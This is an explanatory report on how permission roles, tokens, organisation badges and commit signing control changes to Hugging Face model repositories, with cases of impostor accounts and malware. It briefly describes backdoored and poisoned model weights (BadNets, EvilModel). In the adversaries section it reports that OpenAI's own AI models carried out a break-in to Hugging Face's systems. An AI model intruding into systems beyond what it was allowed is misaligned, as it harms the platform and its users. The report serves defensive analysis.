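# Permission models, organisation verification and commit signing as controls on model repositories

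## What is a model repository, and what does it mean to know who changed it?

A model hub is a website that hosts machine-learning models for download. The most important files on it contain weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so engineers often start from one that somebody else has published. They run it as it stands or train it a little further on their own data (fine-tuning). *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model Supply Chain* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) treats this reuse as a supply chain, because a fault in one published model can spread to the products that other people build on it. The study counted 60,904 public models on the largest hub, which the company Hugging Face runs. Hugging Face now reports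 more than two million.

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and publish a model, so a person who downloads one relies on a stranger and on everyone who has changed the files since. Hugging Face offers three controls over such changes. Account permissions determine who may alter a model, a badge marks organisations whose identity the company has checked, and commit signing lets a contributor attach a cryptographic signature to a change. How a change reaches Hugging Face determines what each control can prove.

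### From an edit to a download

Hugging Face hosts each model as a repository in Git, the version-control system that programmers use to track changes to source code (Hugging Face, *Repositories*). A model repository is therefore a folder with a record of its changes. It holds the weights, the configuration files and any code or information a developer needs to run the model (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*). It usually also holds a model card, a page that describes the model. The repository's name gives the owner and then the model, as in Saraf and Balassiano's invented example, AIOrg/Translator_v1. The owner is either one person or an organisation, a shared account with several members. The people whose accounts may change the repository are its maintainers.

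Suppose a maintainer of Translator_v1 wants to replace the weights with a better set. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* describes several ways to do this, and using Git directly shows the steps most clearly. The maintainer clones the repository, which copies it to their own computer, and puts the new file in the folder. They then record a commit, a snapshot of the whole folder with a short message such as "First model version". These steps all happen on the maintainer's computer. When the maintainer pushes the commit, which sends it to the hub, the hub checks their credentials, which can be a password, an access token (a secret string that lets a program act for an account) or a cryptographic key registered to the account. If the account has the right to change the repository, the hub accepts the commit and moves the main branch, a label for the current version, to the new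 snapshot.

A maintainer can also upload the file through a web page or with a single typed command. Someone without permission to change the repository can open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or refuse.

To use a model, a developer usually writes its two-part name in code, and a software library fetches the version that the main branch points to at that moment. A new commit can therefore reach many users without any decision on their part. With revision pinning, the developer instead requests one exact commit and keeps getting it whatever the maintainers do later.

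### Hashes, pointer files and signatures

According to Git's documentation, a commit must contain an identifier for the complete folder, the identifier of the previous commit (the first commit has none, and a merge has two or more), an author with a time, a committer with a time, and a message. The author is whoever did the work and the committer is whoever recorded it, usually the same person.

The identifiers are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and if the function is sound, nobody can in practice construct a different file that produces it too. Git names every commit by the hash of its contents, which include the hash of the folder and the hash of the previous commit. Changing a single character in an old version would change the identifier of that version and of every later one. A commit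 therefore never changes once it exists, and even Git's command for "amending" a commit creates a new one with a new identifier. A branch can move to a different commit, so a downloader can know exactly which files to expect from a commit's hash but not from a branch name such as "main".

Model files run to gigabytes and sometimes terabytes, and a clone fetches every past version of every file, so a repository that kept its weights in Git would soon become impractical to copy. Hugging Face's *Xet* describes how the company instead keeps large files in separate storage and leaves a small pointer file in the Git repository in place of each one. The pointer records the large file's size, its SHA-256 hash, and a second hash for finding the file in Xet, the storage system that Hugging Face adopted after it bought the start-up XetHub in 2024 (Hugging Face, *Xet History & Overview*). The commit's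 hash covers the pointer, which contains the hash of the weights, so the commit identifier also fixes the contents of the weights, provided that somebody computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one in the pointer.

A hash can show that two files are the same, but not who made them. A signature links a message to a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key. If one character of the message changes, the check fails. A commit signature covers the hash of the folder and the name in the author field. It shows that somebody who held the private key signed those contents. Linking the key to a person requires other information, which on Hugging Face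 comes from the account to which the user uploaded the public key.

### The author field is free text

The name on an unsigned commit is whatever the sender typed, because Git takes it from settings on the sender's own computer. GitHub, the largest host of source code, tells users in *Setting your username in Git* that they may use any text as their Git name and that this name is separate from their GitHub account. A reply on Git's mailing list confirms that the `--author` option accepts any text in the form of a name and an email address. It adds that the committer's details can come from variables that the user sets by hand, so the committer's name is no more reliable than the author's.

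Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who can push but "does not authenticate the actual commit authors". It gives the example that anyone can record a commit as "Elon Musk" with a tesla.com address and push it to GitHub, where the commit will link to Musk's profile.

Every push therefore involves both the account whose credentials the hub checked and the typed name in the commit, and the two may not match. Git's commit format has no required field for the pushing account, so someone who clones a repository and reads its history sees the typed name, and learns which account pushed the commit only if the hub keeps and shows that information separately. A mismatch can be innocent, since maintainers often push a colleague's work under the colleague's name. But an employee who wanted to plant a fault could also put a colleague's name on the commit so that the colleague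 would be blamed.

### Five claims that sound like one

When somebody says that they know who changed a model, they may mean any of the following.

1. The account had permission to make the change. The hub can settle this itself, because it checks credentials at each push.
2. The account's owner made the change. A thief who pushes with a stolen token passes the hub's check exactly as the owner would.
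3. The named author wrote the change. The owner of the account may have typed somebody else's name, honestly or not.
4. The files have not changed since. An intruder with access to the hub's storage might replace a file after the push.
5. The change does no harm. An author with an excellent reputation can publish a faulty model, on purpose or after training on data that someone else has tampered with.

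Permissions, badges and signatures bear on the first four claims at most. Permissions control what an account is allowed to do. A badge helps a reader judge which company or university is behind an organisation's account, but it does not link a person to a commit. A signature links a commit to a key, so it is evidence of who made the change and whether the files still match what the signer signed. A harmful model can have correct permissions, a genuine badge and valid signatures, because none of these involves examining what a change does.

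### Why harm is harder to see in weights

For source code, Git compares a commit with the one before it and shows reviewers the lines that the author removed and added. Checking them takes time and people miss things, but a competent programmer can read each line and ask what it is for.

A malicious repository that the security company HiddenLayer found in May 2026 shows how much a reader can learn from code. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) traces the attack to a file called `loader.py`. A function in that file, whose name suggested an integrity check, switched off the verification of secure connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it on the user's Windows machine. The command eventually led to a program that stole passwords. The attacker had padded the file with decoy code, but anyone who opened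 it could see the harmful lines.

When a maintainer replaces a weight file, Git compares only the pointers, so the reviewer sees only that one hash has replaced another. Opening the two weight files would not help much, because further training can change many of the numbers at once and no single number has a meaning that a person could check. Jiang and colleagues describe several attacks that exploit this. A BadNet is a model whose maker has trained it to misbehave on certain inputs. Other researchers have built poisoned weights whose hidden behaviour emerges after a user fine-tunes the model, even when the attacker knows little about the user's data. In an EvilModel, the attacker stores pieces of ordinary malware among the weights, and a program reassembles them when the model runs.

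Testing a model can miss tampering, because some of these attacks leave measured performance intact and a test cannot reveal a trigger that the tester does not think to try. A drop in accuracy is also weak evidence of tampering, because models often fail to match their documented accuracy. Jiang and colleagues audited 239 models on Hugging Face and found that only 148 made accuracy claims that they could check. They failed to reproduce the documented results for a large number of those, and for some the gap exceeded five percentage points, even among models from major technology companies. The study also found that ClamAV, the malware scanner that Hugging Face ran in 2022, was designed for conventional software and could not detect threats specific to neural networks.

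This evidence is four years old and mostly shows what attackers could do. Jiang and colleagues noted that abuse of published models seemed rare compared with abuse of ordinary software. The HiddenLayer case also suggests that attackers might leave weights alone because a script in the same repository achieves their aim with far less effort. Still, a reviewer who has read every line of code in a repository has no comparable way to check that the weights are safe.

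### Five adversaries

Jiang and colleagues divide attackers into insiders and outsiders. On an open hub, an insider is someone with access to the hub's servers, and everyone else, including the maintainers of the models, is an outsider. This division is too coarse for judging permissions, badges and signatures, because a control that stops one outsider may not stop another. Five types of adversary cover the cases that matter here.

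An impostor publisher opens their own account and passes it off as somebody else's. The repository that HiddenLayer found belonged to an account called Open-OSS and copied the model card of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer thinks the figures were almost certainly inflated. Because the impostor created the repository, they are authorised to change it.

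An account thief steals a real maintainer's password, token or signing key. The possible damage depends on how many repositories that maintainer can change. Jiang and colleagues estimated this for each maintainer from the commit histories of all the models on Hugging Face, and found that a small number of people had access to a disproportionate share. The theft of one such account could affect hundreds of models. Their method probably understates the exposure, because commit histories don't show people who have permission to change a repository but have never done so.

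A dishonest maintainer publishes something harmful using their own legitimate rights and genuine key, with their own name in the author field. Everything a downloader could establish about the maintainer's identity would be true.

The intruder in the hub reaches the servers behind the website, which store the files and check credentials, and may not need to push a commit to change a model. A rogue employee would be in the same position. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported a break-in to part of the company's production systems. The attack began with a malicious dataset and gave the attacker several internal credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own AI models had carried out the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies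 say*.

Developers fetch models by name, and someone who later takes over an abandoned name can exploit this. When Saraf and Balassiano published their findings in September 2025, deleting a Hugging Face account released its name for anyone to register. The new owner could then recreate a repository at the old address, and any program that still requested that address would receive the new owner's files. Transferring a repository to another account did not remove the danger, because Hugging Face's redirect from the old address to the new one stopped working once somebody else had registered the old name and created a model there.

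### Open, gated and commercial hubs

A hub can also reduce these risks by limiting who can publish. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues classified eight hubs by who was allowed to publish on them.

| Type | Who may publish | Hubs in the study | Models in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone, with no review of the uploader or the model | Hugging Face | 60,904 |
| Gated | Anyone may submit, and the hub's staff check the model against set criteria | TensorFlow Hub, Model Zoo, PyTorch Hub, ONNX Model Zoo, Modelhub | 2,549 |
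| Commercial | Only the hub's own staff | NVIDIA NGC, MATLAB Model Hub | 510 |

Restricting who can contribute leaves a hub with fewer models. The single open hub held about 95 per cent of all the models in the study. Jiang and colleagues compare the choice to the one between Apple's reviewed app store and the more open one on Android phones, because having fewer contributors makes both malicious changes and useful new models less likely. They inferred the security benefit from how the hubs work and could not measure it, because they had no access to the internal practices of the gated and commercial hubs. Restriction also doesn't remove the threat from insiders, who include the maintainers of gated and commercial hubs. The researchers conclude that an insider could poison weights on any of the three types of hub.

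A curated catalogue may also draw on an open hub. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running models, both listed models from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found models on both services whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, they registered one of the freed account names and uploaded models that gave them access to the machines where the service ran them. Google had put a green check mark beside the Hugging Face models it listed to show that it had verified they would deploy. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer existed.

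## Who can change a repository under a hub's permission rules?

Anyone may publish on Hugging Face, so its permission rules mainly govern who may change a repository's files, rename it or delete it. That depends on whether a person or an organisation owns the repository. A personal account has one user, who controls everything in it, and anyone else who wants to change one of its models has to open a pull request. In an organisation, administrators give each member a role.

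Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* defines four roles: read, contributor, write and admin. Hugging Face has since added a fifth, no_access, which it mentions in *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*. A resource group is a set of repositories with its own list of members.

| Role | Read private repositories | Create repositories | Change files, rename or delete | Manage members |
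|---|---|---|---|---|
| no_access | Only through a resource group | Only through a resource group | Only through a resource group | No |
| read | Yes | No | No | No |
| contributor | Yes | Yes | Only in repositories the member created | No |
| write | Yes | Yes | In any repository | No |
| admin | Yes | Yes | In any repository | Yes |

A member with the write role can push commits with Git, edit or delete files in the browser, and rename or delete any repository the organisation owns. No role can be limited to particular files in a repository, so a colleague given write access only to correct the model card can also replace the weights. Admins also control the organisation itself and can change other members' roles.

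### The least-privilege objection

The rules were coarser in 2022, when Jiang and colleagues found only three roles: reader, writer and admin. A member's role applied to every repository in the organisation. Writers could do almost everything admins could, but they couldn't change the account's settings.

Security engineers try to give each person only the rights their work requires, which is called the principle of least privilege. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) objected in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* that Hugging Face's organisations broke this principle, because a member with write access could modify any model the organisation owned. An attacker who obtained one such member's rights could therefore add malicious code to models the member had never worked on.

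The researchers reached this conclusion by analysing the hub's design. They used its public documentation to diagram how models move from contributors to users, then examined the diagram using STRIDE, a Microsoft method for listing the threats to a system. Two of them checked the diagram by creating and using models through both personal and organisation accounts. The researchers did not count how many members held write access, so the objection concerns what the rules permitted. Organisations may have varied in how carefully they assigned the role.

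An episode at Meta suggests that broad rights can cause trouble. On Hugging Face's forum, Tristan wrote that someone had deleted all of Facebook's models and datasets from the hub and that Hugging Face had to restore them. Tristan did not say who had done it or whether it was an accident. Around the same time, Tristan found they could no longer edit a dataset they had created. A reply explained that an administrator at Meta had reduced Tristan's rights to read-only, which let them open pull requests but not merge them. If the administrator was reacting to the deletion, as Tristan's account implies, the restriction was as coarse as the broad rights had been, because it stopped a maintainer from editing their own work.

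### How far resource groups answer it

Organisations on Hugging Face's paid Team and Enterprise plans can divide their repositories into resource groups. An administrator puts related repositories into a group, adds members, and gives each member a role that applies only there. The roles are read, contributor, write and admin. A group's admin can manage that group's members but not the whole organisation. Members outside the group cannot see its private repositories, but everyone can see its public ones. An organisation that wants strict separation can give a new member the no_access role and add them only to the groups they work in.

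Suppose an organisation has 20 members and 50 repositories, and every member has the write role for all of them. That gives 20 × 50 = 1,000 combinations of a member and a repository they can change. If administrators instead divide the members into five separate groups of 4, each with write access to its own 10 repositories, the total falls to 5 × 4 × 10 = 200. Each member can then change 10 repositories instead of 50, which also limits what someone who stole that member's account could change.

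In practice the reduction would be smaller, because the organisation's administrators can manage every group. If two of the 20 members are administrators, they still have access to all 50 repositories, and the total is 2 × 50 + 18 × 10 = 280 pairs. The number of pairs is also only a rough measure of risk, because an abandoned experiment counts as much as a model with millions of users.

Some settings widen access again. Hugging Face's auto-join lets an administrator add every member of the organisation to a group at a chosen role. It applies immediately to existing members and also covers people who join later. In the example without administrators, turning on auto-join with the write role for one group would give 16 more people access to its 10 repositories, adding 160 pairs. An administrator can also invite someone from outside the organisation through a private repository's settings page.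 According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, the invited person receives read or write access to that repository's whole resource group, which may include other models.

A repository can also belong to only one resource group. In *How to use Gated User Access*, Rohit Bewoor, whose team manages Hugging Face for a company on the Team plan, described how this limit caused a problem. The company's finance staff shared a resource group, and a colleague from another department needed one model in it. Adding the colleague to the group would have exposed all the other finance models. Bewoor's team tried Hugging Face's gated access feature, which lets an owner approve individual users, but the colleague still received an error when opening the repository.

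Hugging Face's support staff suggested creating a second group, moving the model into it, and adding all the finance staff again along with the colleague. Bewoor accepted that this would work but pointed out that if someone left the finance department, an administrator would have to remove them from each group separately. An organisation can reduce this work by linking a group to its staff directory through SCIM, a standard for managing accounts automatically, so that the directory alone determines who is in the group.

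GitHub avoids Bewoor's problem by assigning roles for individual repositories. An older edition of GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* advises organisations to choose roles that give people only the access to a project that they need. An organisation on Hugging Face could get close to per-repository roles by creating a separate resource group for each repository, but with 50 repositories it would have 50 lists of members to maintain.

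Resource groups therefore resolve most of the objection for an organisation that pays for them and keeps its groups small. Organisations on a free plan cannot use them, and their best alternative is the contributor role. Contributors can change only the repositories they created, which suits people who work alone. But when two people maintain the same model, the one who did not create it must either submit pull requests to the other or receive the write role, which covers everything the organisation owns. The criticism from 2023 therefore still largely applies to free organisations with shared models.

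### Access tokens

An access token can limit what a program does on a member's behalf, just as a role limits what the member can do. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types. A read token gives read access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones. A write token also gives write access to every repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token works only on the resources its owner selects, such as one model in one organisation.

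A token cannot exceed its owner's role, so a member with only the read role in an organisation cannot use a write token to change its models. Write tokens are risky when their owners have many rights. For example, if a researcher with the write role in two organisations puts a write token on a shared server to upload one model, anyone who can read the token can change the repositories of both organisations and the researcher's own. A fine-grained token for that model would have exposed only the one repository. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use, so that the owner can cancel one without disrupting the others. It also recommends using only fine-grained tokens for production systems.

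Hugging Face's instructions explain how to delete or replace a token, but they do not mention an expiry date for ordinary tokens. A forgotten token may therefore keep working for years. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* gives administrators on the Team and Enterprise plans a list of the tokens that can access their organisation, partly to help them find those that nobody has used or replaced for a long time.

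Many teams upload models through continuous integration (CI), a service that runs a job whenever somebody changes the code, and they used to store a Hugging Face token in that service. In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced a safer option, described in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), which leaves teams with no permanent token to store or lose. The CI service gives each job a temporary proof of identity, and Hugging Face exchanges this for a short-lived token. A token issued for publishing covers only a particular repository.

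Administrators on the Team and Enterprise plans can choose among three policies for members' tokens:

- The default policy accepts every type of token.
- A stricter policy accepts only fine-grained tokens.
- The strictest policy accepts only fine-grained tokens that an administrator has approved, although tokens that administrators create for themselves need no review.

An organisation that never opens this page keeps the default and continues to accept broad tokens. Under the approval policy, an administrator can deny a token and later reverse that decision. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can also revoke a member's token permanently, whatever the policy. Both actions affect only that organisation, and the token still works elsewhere. The owner of a leaked token can disable it everywhere by deleting it, and anyone who finds it can do the same by submitting it to a public Hugging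 Face service that requires no login.

### Login requirements

Signing in to the website involves different checks. With two-factor authentication, a user gives a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. Users can turn it on themselves, and Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lets Team and Enterprise organisations require it of all members. Hugging Face also accepts passkeys, which let a user sign in with a fingerprint, face scan, screen lock or security key, either instead of the password or as the second factor.

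Single sign-on lets members log in through their employer's identity provider, the service that already manages staff accounts. An organisation can use it to set members' rights on Hugging Face based on their rights at work. Bewoor's company, for example, asks employees to register with their official email address and requires them to use single sign-on to reach the organisation's page.

These measures make it harder to enter an account through the website, but they protect tokens less. Git accepts a token in place of a password, and a script that uploads a model at night has to run without anyone entering a code. So even if a company requires two-factor login from every employee, an old notebook may still contain a write token that works without the second factor.

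### Can an organisation require review before a change?

These rules determine who may write to a repository. Software teams often also want to prevent anyone with write access from changing the main branch alone, which GitHub supports through branch protection. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can require a set number of approving reviews, and collaborators can then change the branch only through a pull request that has received them. Someone who stole one account would therefore need another person's approval to change the branch.

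Branch protection can also preserve the record of changes. Git normally refuses a push that would discard commits already on a branch, but a user can override this with a force push, which replaces the branch's history with another version. According to an older edition of the same page, GitHub blocks users from force pushing to protected branches or deleting them by default. Another rule rejects commits that lack a verified signature.

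The UK Health Security Agency's standard for its software teams, *Branch protection rules*, requires them to block force pushes and obtain at least one approval for every change. If the author adds a commit after approval, the approval lapses and someone must review the new version. Otherwise, an author could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful one. The agency recommends signed commits but does not require them. GitHub's rules also depend on administrators, who can switch them on or off.

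Hugging Face does not document a setting for required review, protected history or compulsory signatures. *Advanced Security*, the page where such settings would most naturally appear, covers two-factor login, approval of new members, and the visibility of the member list and repositories, but none of these three rules. Their absence from the page is weaker evidence than a clear statement from the company, but the rest of the documentation is also consistent with Hugging Face not having them. The write role explicitly includes pushing with Git and editing files in the browser, and Jiang and colleagues described commit signing as optional in 2022.

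Teams on Hugging Face can agree to use pull requests, which Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* describes as a simpler version of those on other Git hosts. A contributor pushes the proposed change to the same repository under a special reference, a label separate from the main branch. But a colleague with write access can ignore the agreement and push directly to the main branch.

Maintainers can also rewrite a repository's history. Hugging Face's software library includes a function that squashes a branch, replacing all its commits with a single one that contains the current files. A respondent in the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* called it a "power-user method" for reducing the number of commits. In another thread, *Impossible to delete lfs files*, a respondent said the function needs a token with write access and suggested a force push to the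 main branch as an alternative.

meganariley's *test-squash*, a test repository from a member of Hugging Face's staff, shows the result of squashing a branch. Its main branch shows one commit, which Hugging Face labels "verified", and every file appears to date from the squash. Maintainers have innocent reasons to squash a branch, such as saving storage, but anyone who later reads the branch's history cannot see who made the earlier changes. As far as the documentation shows, one person with write access could replace a model's weights without review and then remove the commit that recorded the change from the main branch.

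An organisation can partly work around this by giving only two or three members the write role and most others the read role, so that everyone without write access has to propose changes through pull requests. The few with write access can still change the main branch on their own. An organisation can also make all new repositories private and allow only administrators to make them public, so that an administrator has to approve a model's first release. Once the model is public, however, a member with write access can replace its weights without anyone's approval.

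Other model hubs have had stricter rules. When Jiang and colleagues studied TensorFlow Hub in 2022, maintainers needed approval to release an update to a model as well as its first version. Members of an organisation could not skip this check, whereas they can skip a pull request on Hugging Face. The ONNX Model Zoo distributed its models through GitHub, so its maintainers could use GitHub's branch rules. Both hubs were far smaller than Hugging Face, with 1,273 models on TensorFlow Hub and 11 in the ONNX Model Zoo. Human review of every update would be much harder at Hugging Face's size. Optional branch rules would not require hub staff to review models, since an organisation's own members would do it.

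### What a permission check proves

According to the documentation for its Xet storage, Hugging Face lets a program upload new weights only if the program's token has write access to the repository and to the branch or other reference that the upload would change. A successful upload therefore proves that the uploader presented valid credentials with sufficient rights at that moment.

A host can confirm that credentials are valid but not who used them, even when nobody has stolen anything. Hugging Face notes that members can share a fine-grained token within their organisation without affecting their own accounts, so several people may push under one person's name. Enterprise organisations can also create service accounts, which Hugging Face introduced in its *Changelog* (2026) as identities for automated work that belong to the organisation and not to any individual. GitHub has a similar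 difficulty with deploy keys, which are cryptographic keys that give access to a repository, and warns that anyone with a copy of the private key can keep using it after leaving the organisation. In each case, only the organisation's own records, if it keeps any, could identify the person who used the credentials.

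## What does a verified organisation badge prove about a publisher?

A hub can check which account pushed a change, but a downloader can't tell from this whether an account named after a company is connected to that company. Hugging Face addresses this with a badge, the word "Verified" on an organisation's page. The badge shows that Hugging Face staff have accepted a link between the account and an internet domain, such as example.com.

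An account's name alone is poor evidence of who runs it, because Hugging Face gives each name to whoever registers it first. *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, by the security company Protect AI, describes a scan of more than 500,000 models that found impostors using the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Several of these accounts hosted models with malicious code. Another impostor published a model under the name of Alshaya Group, a retail company. Loading the file would have sent the user's environment variables, which often include passwords for online services, to the attacker's server. Hugging Face's own scan had not flagged the model.

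Some disputes over names involve no malware. In *How do we report & take down an organization impersonating our org?*, davidxmle wrote that a former employee had registered their company's name on Hugging Face. The company had to add "-io" to its own account name, and the former employee's account came first in searches. davidxmle could find no button for reporting the account, and a reply gave an email address to contact. Hugging Face's *Moderation* now explains how to report a repository or comment but gives no procedure for reporting an organisation's name. Reporting a repository also opens a public discussion, which the impostor can read.

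### How an organisation gets the badge

Hugging Face's documentation and the replies on its forum together give the following procedure.

1. An administrator opens the Account tab in the organisation's settings and enters its domain name, as Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* describes.
2. The settings show the request as pending.
3. Hugging Face's staff review the request by hand.
4. If they accept it, the badge appears on the organisation's page.

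The wait for verification has confused some administrators. In the forum thread *Organization Verification*, abdusahmbzuai asked why the request said "pending verification" when no email had arrived. A staff member replied that the review was manual and that the organisation had since received its badge. In 2026, KhalidF asked in *Organization email domain pending verification* about a request that seemed stuck, and was told that staff review requests regularly and that the badge would appear soon "if everything looks good". Neither reply explained what staff look at.

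Staff also refuse requests from people who say they represent a genuine organisation. The person who started the forum thread *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization* worked for a large research company with two organisations on Hugging Face, only one of which received a badge. The employee received no email about the refusal and found it by accident in the settings. The only reply passed the problem to a member of staff. There may have been a good reason, such as a rule that each domain can belong to only one organisation, but Hugging Face's instructions for administrators mention no such rule.

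A missing badge is weak evidence that an account is fake. The owner may never have asked for one, may still be waiting, or may have been refused. The evidence is stronger when more genuine publishers have badges.

### GitHub's test of domain ownership

GitHub has a similar badge but a more explicit test, described in its *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*. The test relies on the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to find the servers for a web address. An owner of the organisation enters a domain on GitHub and receives text to add to that domain's DNS records. Only somebody who can edit the records can add it. Once the change has spread, which can take up to 72 hours, the owner asks GitHub to look for the text.

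The website and email address on the organisation's profile must also match the verified domain. Otherwise, an impostor could verify a domain they owned while displaying somebody else's web address. If the website and email address use different domains, the owner has to verify both, and GitHub treats www.example.com and example.com as different.

A verified badge shows that, at the time of the check, someone with owner rights in the organisation could edit the domain's records or had help from someone who could. GitHub introduced the badge in *Organization domain verification* (2018) to make developers more confident that an organisation was the official home of a project. Its first examples included Airbnb and curl, a program for transferring files. The badge supports that conclusion only if the reader knows the project's real web address, because someone who bought a domain that looked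 like Airbnb's could add the required text to that domain's records as easily as Airbnb could to its own.

Hugging Face's manual review could do better here, because a reviewer might notice that a domain imitates a famous company and could check whether the organisation's page makes false claims about its owner. The staff member who answered abdusahmbzuai described the badge as "testifying that the org is who they claim they are", which is a stronger claim than ownership of a domain. But Hugging Face has not published its criteria, so a downloader cannot tell how much checking supports that claim. It is safest to assume only that the badge links an account to a domain.

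### Joining an organisation by email address

The domain setting on Hugging Face also affects who can join an organisation. Once an administrator specifies a domain, any user with an email address at that domain can join. Other people need an invitation, or an administrator has to add them or approve their request.

Letting people join with an email address at the organisation's domain saves work for a company that wants all its staff in one organisation. It is riskier for a university, whose students may have addresses at the same domain as its researchers, or for a company that gives addresses to temporary contractors. An intruder who takes over an employee's mailbox could also open a new Hugging Face account with that address and join, even if the employee had never used Hugging Face.

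Organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans can require an administrator to approve people who join this way. Hugging Face lists this setting only for those plans, so a free organisation that wants the badge apparently has to accept anyone with a matching address. The setting's description ends with "This adds a verified badge to your organization page". "This" more likely refers to verifying the domain than to requiring approval, because staff on the forum told KhalidF to expect a badge and mentioned upgrading to a paid plan only as a separate option.

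Hugging Face's documentation does not specify which role people receive when they join by email address. The closest evidence is in Hugging Face's *Single Sign-On (SSO)*, which explains how an organisation can assign roles based on its staff directory. A member whose directory information matches none of the organisation's rules receives the organisation's default role, which an administrator can change in the Members section of the settings. The same default probably applies to people who join by email address, because the hub has only their address on which to base a role.

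If so, the administrators' choice of default role matters a great deal. Even a member with the contributor role could publish a new model under the organisation's name and badge, and one with the write role could replace the weights of any existing model. An administrator who chose "write" when the organisation had five members who all knew one another might forget to change it before entering a domain that thousands of people share.

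Resource groups with auto-join can add to these rights. If a group's auto-join role is write, somebody who joined the organisation by email with the read role would also get write access to that group's models. Hugging Face lets the administrator exclude members who have no access to the wider organisation, but not members with the read role. An administrator therefore needs to check both the default role and each such group's auto-join role before entering a domain.

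People can also remain members after losing the email address that let them join. Hugging Face's instructions describe how administrators can remove a member but do not mention automatic removal when someone changes employer. Organisations that pay for single sign-on can limit this problem, because by default members have to log in through their employer again after seven days. A former employee whose work account no longer exists would fail that login.

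### What the badge leaves out

The company page *Definely* on Hugging Face shows that the badge has little to do with particular models. The page displays "Verified" next to a link to definely.com and lists eight team members, but the company has published no models, so Hugging Face staff evidently gave the badge without any public model to examine. If one of the eight later publishes a model there, it will appear under a verified organisation even if nobody at Hugging Face has looked at it.

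A verified organisation badge does not link any commit to a person. It also does not show that each member works for the company, because administrators can add people from elsewhere. Because the badge belongs to the account, an attacker who takes over a verified organisation's account can publish under the badge.

A badge also becomes weaker evidence as it ages. Neither Hugging Face's documentation on organisations nor the forum replies mention rechecking a badge after staff have granted it. Staff told KhalidF that they regularly review verifications, but they were answering a question about a new request. Hugging Face may recheck badges without announcing it, but a downloader has no grounds for assuming that it does. The badge on Definely's page also has no date, so a reader cannot tell how long ago staff checked the domain.

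According to GitHub's instructions, the owner may delete the verification text from the domain's records once the badge appears. Keeping the badge therefore cannot depend on GitHub finding that text again, although GitHub might use some other check that it does not describe.

Rechecking matters because companies close, merge and let their domains expire. Suppose a start-up verifies its domain on Hugging Face, publishes a popular model and then fails. Its domain expires and a stranger buys it. If the organisation still exists on Hugging Face with the old setting, the stranger could create an email address at the domain and use it to join, unless an administrator has to approve new members. The badge would still be there, and if the default role were write, the stranger could replace the model. This scenario is inferred from Hugging Face's joining rule and is not a reported attack. Periodically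 checking who owns the domain could prevent it.

### The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. OpenAI published it as openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, HiddenLayer identified a malicious copy, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The attacker had kept even the description's link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main difference was a new instruction to download the repository and run one of two files, which started the malware on Windows.

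The repository had about 244,000 downloads and collected 667 likes in under 18 hours as it rose to the top of the trending list. The names of the accounts that liked it support HiddenLayer's judgement that the figures were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. The evidence about the downloads is less direct because HiddenLayer did not publish a similar breakdown of them. Nobody can use the download total to estimate how many people ran the malware.

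Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical malicious script on 24 April. The repository names included those of well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and several ended in "gguf", a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Individual enthusiasts often convert other people's models to this format and publish the results under their own names. Hugging Face describes its badge as a feature for organisations, so these enthusiasts don't have one, and a user looking for a converted model would have had no reason to expect anthfu to have a badge.

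A badge could have helped a careful visitor to the Open-OSS page, but only a little. The page already showed that the owner was "Open-OSS" and not "openai", and a visitor who overlooked the wrong name would probably also have overlooked a missing badge. Protect AI considers the absence easy to miss on the website, and nan, another participant in abdusahmbzuai's forum thread, provides an example. nan complained that strangers had registered an organisation in the name of nan's company, with its logo and other details, and wondered how they had passed verification. A member of staff assumed that nan meant the account jina-ai and pointed out that it had no badge. nan had taken the account for a verified one despite having a strong interest in exposing it.

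Visitors could also rely on signs of popularity, which were more noticeable than a badge. Anyone with enough automated accounts can produce likes, whereas a badge requires a domain and the approval of Hugging Face's staff. But the trending list put the repository in front of people who might not have been thinking about its publisher. Hugging Face could help such users by warning them when an unverified account publishes a near copy of a verified organisation's model card. It could also keep new, unverified accounts off the trending list for a few days, though that would delay recognition for honest newcomers.

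The badge does not help people who download models through code, because they need not open the organisation's page. Protect AI noted that a program fetching a model this way had no way to indicate that the model came from a verified organisation. A company can add its own check by letting staff download only from organisations on an approved list. Protect AI recommends automatic screening for verified organisations and sells a product that does it, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. Its observation about downloads does not depend on the product, though, and applies equally when somebody else takes over a trustworthy publisher's old name.

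### Names that change hands

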